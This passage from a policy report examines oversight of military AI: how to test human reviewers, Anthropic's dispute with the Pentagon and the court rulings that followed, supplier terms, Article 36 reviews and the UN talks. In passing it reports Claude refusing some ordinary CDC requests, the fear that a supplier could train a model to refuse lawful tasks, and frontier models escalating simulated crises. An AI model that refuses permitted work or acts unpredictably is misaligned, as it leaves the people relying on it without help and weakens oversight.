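These controls are best at stopping an attack that someone can see is wrong, and are weaker when the information behind the attack is wrong. A lawyer looking at the old record for Minab would have seen a military compound, which is normally a lawful target. Making commanders responsible gives them a reason to be careful, but they still need recent satellite images and the staff to look for them.

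Planting errors among the software's proposals would show how well human reviewers catch mistakes, and might have exposed the problem behind the Minab strike. The rejection rate alone is not enough, because reviewers who reject 1% of proposals may be checking very accurate software or approving almost everything without much scrutiny. If reviewers caught 95 of 100 planted errors at wartime speed, the Pentagon would have a strong case that they provide real control. If they caught only 40, naming a responsible commander would offer little reassurance.

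Other useful facts are the number of waivers and refusals under Directive 3000.09, the latest error rates found by testers who don't work for the supplier, and what the Pentagon changed after each serious mistake. The Pentagon could publish most of these as totals without revealing how to fool a system. Where even a total would help an enemy, cleared congressional staff and GAO auditors could check the records in secret and report whether the controls worked. That would require the Pentagon to keep the records, but in GAO's survey three of the ten components did not know whether anyone would be monitoring their system's outputs.

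## Limits set by companies, treaties and other governments

A company can refuse to sell AI for certain uses, and a treaty can ban those uses for every state that joins it. Both kinds of limit suffered setbacks in 2026. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, a supplier that insisted on two restrictions, and in November the United States and Russia kept UN talks from moving on to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

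### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public history of what followed.

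Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

The company's chief executive defended the two restrictions on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he argued that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability.

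His objection to mass surveillance was mostly about law and democratic values. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would weaken his case against autonomous weapons but make mass surveillance more dangerous.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

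Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree and threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it did not. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei objected that the first threat treated his company as a danger while the second treated its product as essential.

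Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later, and American forces used Claude to help choose targets.

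The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts. Two days before the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

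### The Pentagon's case

Elected officials, unlike a software company's directors, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. If Congress has allowed a type of weapon and military lawyers have approved its use, the Pentagon sees no reason why a supplier should be able to overrule them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this argument more calmly than Trump or Hegseth did. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a company creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

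Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. He argued that a ship's crew with missiles approaching could not wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

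The restrictions could also be hard to interpret. A single drone may be semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in another, and the supplier and the commander might classify the same mode differently. Safeguards can block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic largely fixed the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

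The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic prohibited, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the restrictions would have limited it little at first. But the Pentagon could reasonably worry about the precedent, since the next supplier might ask for many more restrictions.

### Two courts and two laws

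Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two laws against it. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a law meant to prevent sabotage. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

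A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

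Lin's evidence only partly answers Katsas. A model already on a military network does not change, but suppliers replace models every few months, and Anthropic could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it. These tests would probably catch frequent refusals but might miss those that occur only in rare situations. The Pentagon has the same problem with every supplier's models.

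On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably grant it. For now the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems and keeping it out of Pentagon work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

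### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models only in data centres and keeps its own safety software in place. In a leaked memo, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

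OpenAI's limit on weapons depends heavily on the Pentagon's rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Keeping the models in data centres may be a more effective limit, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach them. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for weapons that remain connected.

In February 2025, Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It has not published its 2026 agreement for classified work, but press accounts describe similar terms. The Pentagon may use the models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement describes them as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, a word that neither the agreement nor the directive defines. However, Google cannot veto lawful operations under the agreement.

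On 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry add that Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Even without that requirement, companies would struggle to maintain a restriction, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If each of the eight independently had a 90% chance of insisting on the same restriction, there would be a 57% chance that at least one would not.

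### Who should decide, and is the claim true?

A person can agree with Amodei that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons and still think the Pentagon should decide whether to use them. Aircraft makers, for instance, tell an air force how much weight a wing can bear, but a commander may decide to exceed that limit in an emergency. Someone might also trust the models and still want suppliers to be free to refuse a sale.

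Kane and Chaudhry see several problems with leaving such decisions to companies. But they argue that the Pentagon has weakened its claim to be the sole judge by cutting its ability to check AI. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since Hegseth reduced its staff. The Pentagon now also has a reason to prefer suppliers that impose few restrictions when it can't independently verify what they deliver.

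Congress could settle who sets limits on military AI by writing them into law, which would bind every supplier and every defence secretary. Several senators proposed this in 2026. Liang notes that the Senate committee's text was less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

Neither court ruling shows whether Amodei's claim about reliability is true, and no public trial has measured how often a frontier model attacks the wrong target when it controls a weapon. The indirect evidence mostly supports him. Steckler finds that drone systems combining images with language-based reasoning are still used mostly in simulations and demonstrations. He also notes that Waymo's driverless cars, which carry far bulkier sensors than a small drone and drive only on approved roads, still need help from remote staff in difficult situations. Frontier models have also escalated simulated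 crises and mistaken real computer systems for parts of an exercise.

Amodei's claim has limits. He made it in February, and developers have released better models since. It concerns frontier models, so it does not apply to simpler autonomous systems that defend ships from missiles. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but less about military tasks and how often soldiers fail at them.

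The judges who ruled for the Pentagon also doubted Claude's reliability. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They treated these doubts as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but the doubts are an equally good reason to keep any such model, from any of the eight suppliers, away from autonomous weapons.

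A contract could have ended the restriction once a model passed a test. The two sides could have agreed on the task, a maximum rate of wrongful attacks and an independent tester. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 realistic trials without a wrongful attack. The Pentagon would still have had to accept that a supplier could make it wait for the result.

### Article 36 and weapons that change

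Treaties bind governments whichever supplier they use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, is the rule closest to a testing requirement. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

For an autonomous drone, reviewers would first check whether any treaty bans that type of weapon. They would then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. Lawyers cannot answer the last question without technical evidence, such as how often the drone confuses tanks with buses and in what weather. But Article 36 sets no maximum error rate or minimum amount of testing.

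The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, advises states in its 2006 guide to legal weapons reviews to review a weapon again if it is modified after approval. This is fairly simple when engineers fit a new warhead. With AI, an update that makes a weapon better at finding targets can also make it more dangerous to civilians. Suppose a drone is searching an area with 100 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Its approved software flags 80 of the military vehicles and 20 of the civilian ones, and an update raises those figures to 90 and 40. The drone now finds more targets but flags twice as many civilian vehicles, and the lawyer's approval was based on the old figures.

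Because reviewing every small update in full would be impractical, a state could approve a weapon within set limits, such as a maximum false-alarm rate on a fixed set of tests, and review it again whenever an update breaches those limits. If a weapon keeps learning after soldiers launch it, nobody can test the final version beforehand. Reviewers would have to approve strict limits on what the weapon can learn, or reject it.

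More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, although American forces review new weapons under their own policy. Members don't have to publish their reviews, and no international inspector checks them. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare". If it doesn't, a system like Maven could be used without any legal review.

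### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles, one of which is that risk assessment should be part of a weapon's design, testing and deployment.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The members instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028,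 and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

After more than ten years of talks, the experts now have an instrument to draft. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, and the states that opposed a treaty can still reject a binding version when the drafting ends.

Support for a treaty is broad but somewhat hard to count. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists all 98 as supporters, whereas JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiations. These states could write their own treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Five European countries that border Russia or Belarus have since left the landmine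 treaty because they feared a Russian attack, so even members may abandon a ban when they feel threatened.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave much military AI uncovered. It would not have applied to the Minab strike, for example, because people approved the target.

### Who must show that a system works?

Outside the United States, the burden of proof before use falls on different people:

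| Government | Who must show that a military AI system works |
|---|---|
| Britain | The defence team responsible for the system |
| European Union | Nobody under the AI Act; each member state sets its own military rules |
| China | The state, which must review new weapons under Article 36 but publishes little about how |
| Israel | The military, through internal checks |
| Ukraine | The manufacturer, briefly, and then the crews who use the system |

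Britain has the clearest public rule. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It requires teams to manage the risks of an AI system from planning to retirement, and each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. The directive covers both weapons and software that advises people, so it would apply to a British version of Maven, the American system that Directive 3000.09 exempts. JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. The ministry also judges its own evidence, so the directive's effect depends on whether senior officers ever reject a system.

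The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of many high-risk civilian systems to show that the systems meet its standards before selling them. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because national security remains the responsibility of member states. The exclusion depends on how a product is used rather than who makes it, so if a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act can apply to the police force's version while the army relies on its own tests.

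China said at UN talks in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover one with a working off switch, however often it hit the wrong target. China has not published test results showing how often its own systems hit the wrong target.

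Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I and has published little about how it tests targeting software. In the Lavender case, officers reportedly tested the software and accepted its error rate. A duty to test would therefore not have changed their decision unless someone outside the unit had also set a maximum error rate.

Ukraine is a party to the protocol, but it approves drones quickly and then relies mostly on crews to abandon the ones that fail. Crews cannot easily judge an autonomous drone that flies out of contact and attacks something they never see.
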